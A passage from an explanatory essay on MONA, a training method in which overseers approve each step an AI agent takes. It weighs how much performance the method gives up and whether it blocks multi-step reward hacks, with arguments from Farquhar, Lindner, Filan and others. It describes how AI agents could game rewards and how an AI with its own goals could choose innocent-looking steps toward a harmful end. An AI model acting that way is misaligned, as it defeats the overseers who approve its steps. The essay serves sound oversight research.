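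If an AI's advantage is execution, MONA loses little performance, because the overseer recognizes the good steps and the AI takes them faster, more consistently and on a larger scale than a person could. If the advantage comes from moves that no overseer would approve, MONA loses a lot. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's move 37.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it. Lindner agreed that a team of experts might have approved it after a debate. Filan added that some of the programs' opening moves make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that amateur, which would directly measure how much performance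 MONA gives up.

Lindner expects MONA agents to become significantly superhuman because judging an idea is easier than having it. He often recognizes a great research proposal that he would not have come up with himself. Alpöge's reaction to Claude's chain of theta lifts supports this view. But chess grandmasters considered AlphaZero's move and chose another, which suggests that even experts would not approve some good ideas.

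If some plans work only for an AI, how many useful plans supervision rules out also depends on what the overseer asks about each step. The safest question is whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally, but this would rule out any plan that needs the AI's precision. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often ask instead whether the step would help if the AI finished the task. This allows more plans, but it requires the overseer to know what the AI can do.

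Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for AI systems so capable that people could no longer evaluate their results reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

### When acceptable steps add up to a bad result

An overseer might approve every step an AI takes and still dislike the result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that produce streams of small, low-stakes actions whose combined effects can be severe. In a blog post about the *MONA* paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the path to a disastrous hack could be the one that looks best to people at each step.

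They reply that MONA gives an agent no incentive to look for such a path. Ordinary training reinforces early steps that lead to a reward at the end, whereas a MONA agent would have to find the whole sequence by accident. They think this is unlikely and much less dangerous than a deliberate search. Overseers can also keep each step small enough that it can't do great harm by itself.

Filan supported the point with an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer has to imagine the future to approve a step, but may imagine only part of it. For example, an overseer might correctly foresee that a new company will make large profits, but not that it will make them improperly. That overseer would approve the company, while a less perceptive one would see no reason to and a more perceptive one would reject it. Lindner thought such partial foresight was unlikely when a person imagines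 each stage of the plan. He agreed that it could happen, especially if the overseer relied on a prediction market, and he had no general solution.

Lindner's example shows that looking further ahead, but not to the end, can lead to a worse choice. One path brings rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another brings −1, +10 and −100. An agent that considers only the first reward picks the better path by luck, while one that considers the first two picks the worse path and ends with a total of −91 instead of +91. Because such cases exist, the researchers could not prove that MONA prevents every multi-step reward hack.

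The reply is strongest against harmful plans that an AI would otherwise learn by being rewarded for them. It doesn't cover an AI that already has its own goals, which might choose an innocent-looking step because of where it leads. Overseers could reduce both risks by regularly reviewing everything the AI has done so far as well as its next step. But that helps only if they would recognize a harmful plan after seeing more of it, which is much more likely if p.b. is right about how an AI would win than if Yudkowsky is.
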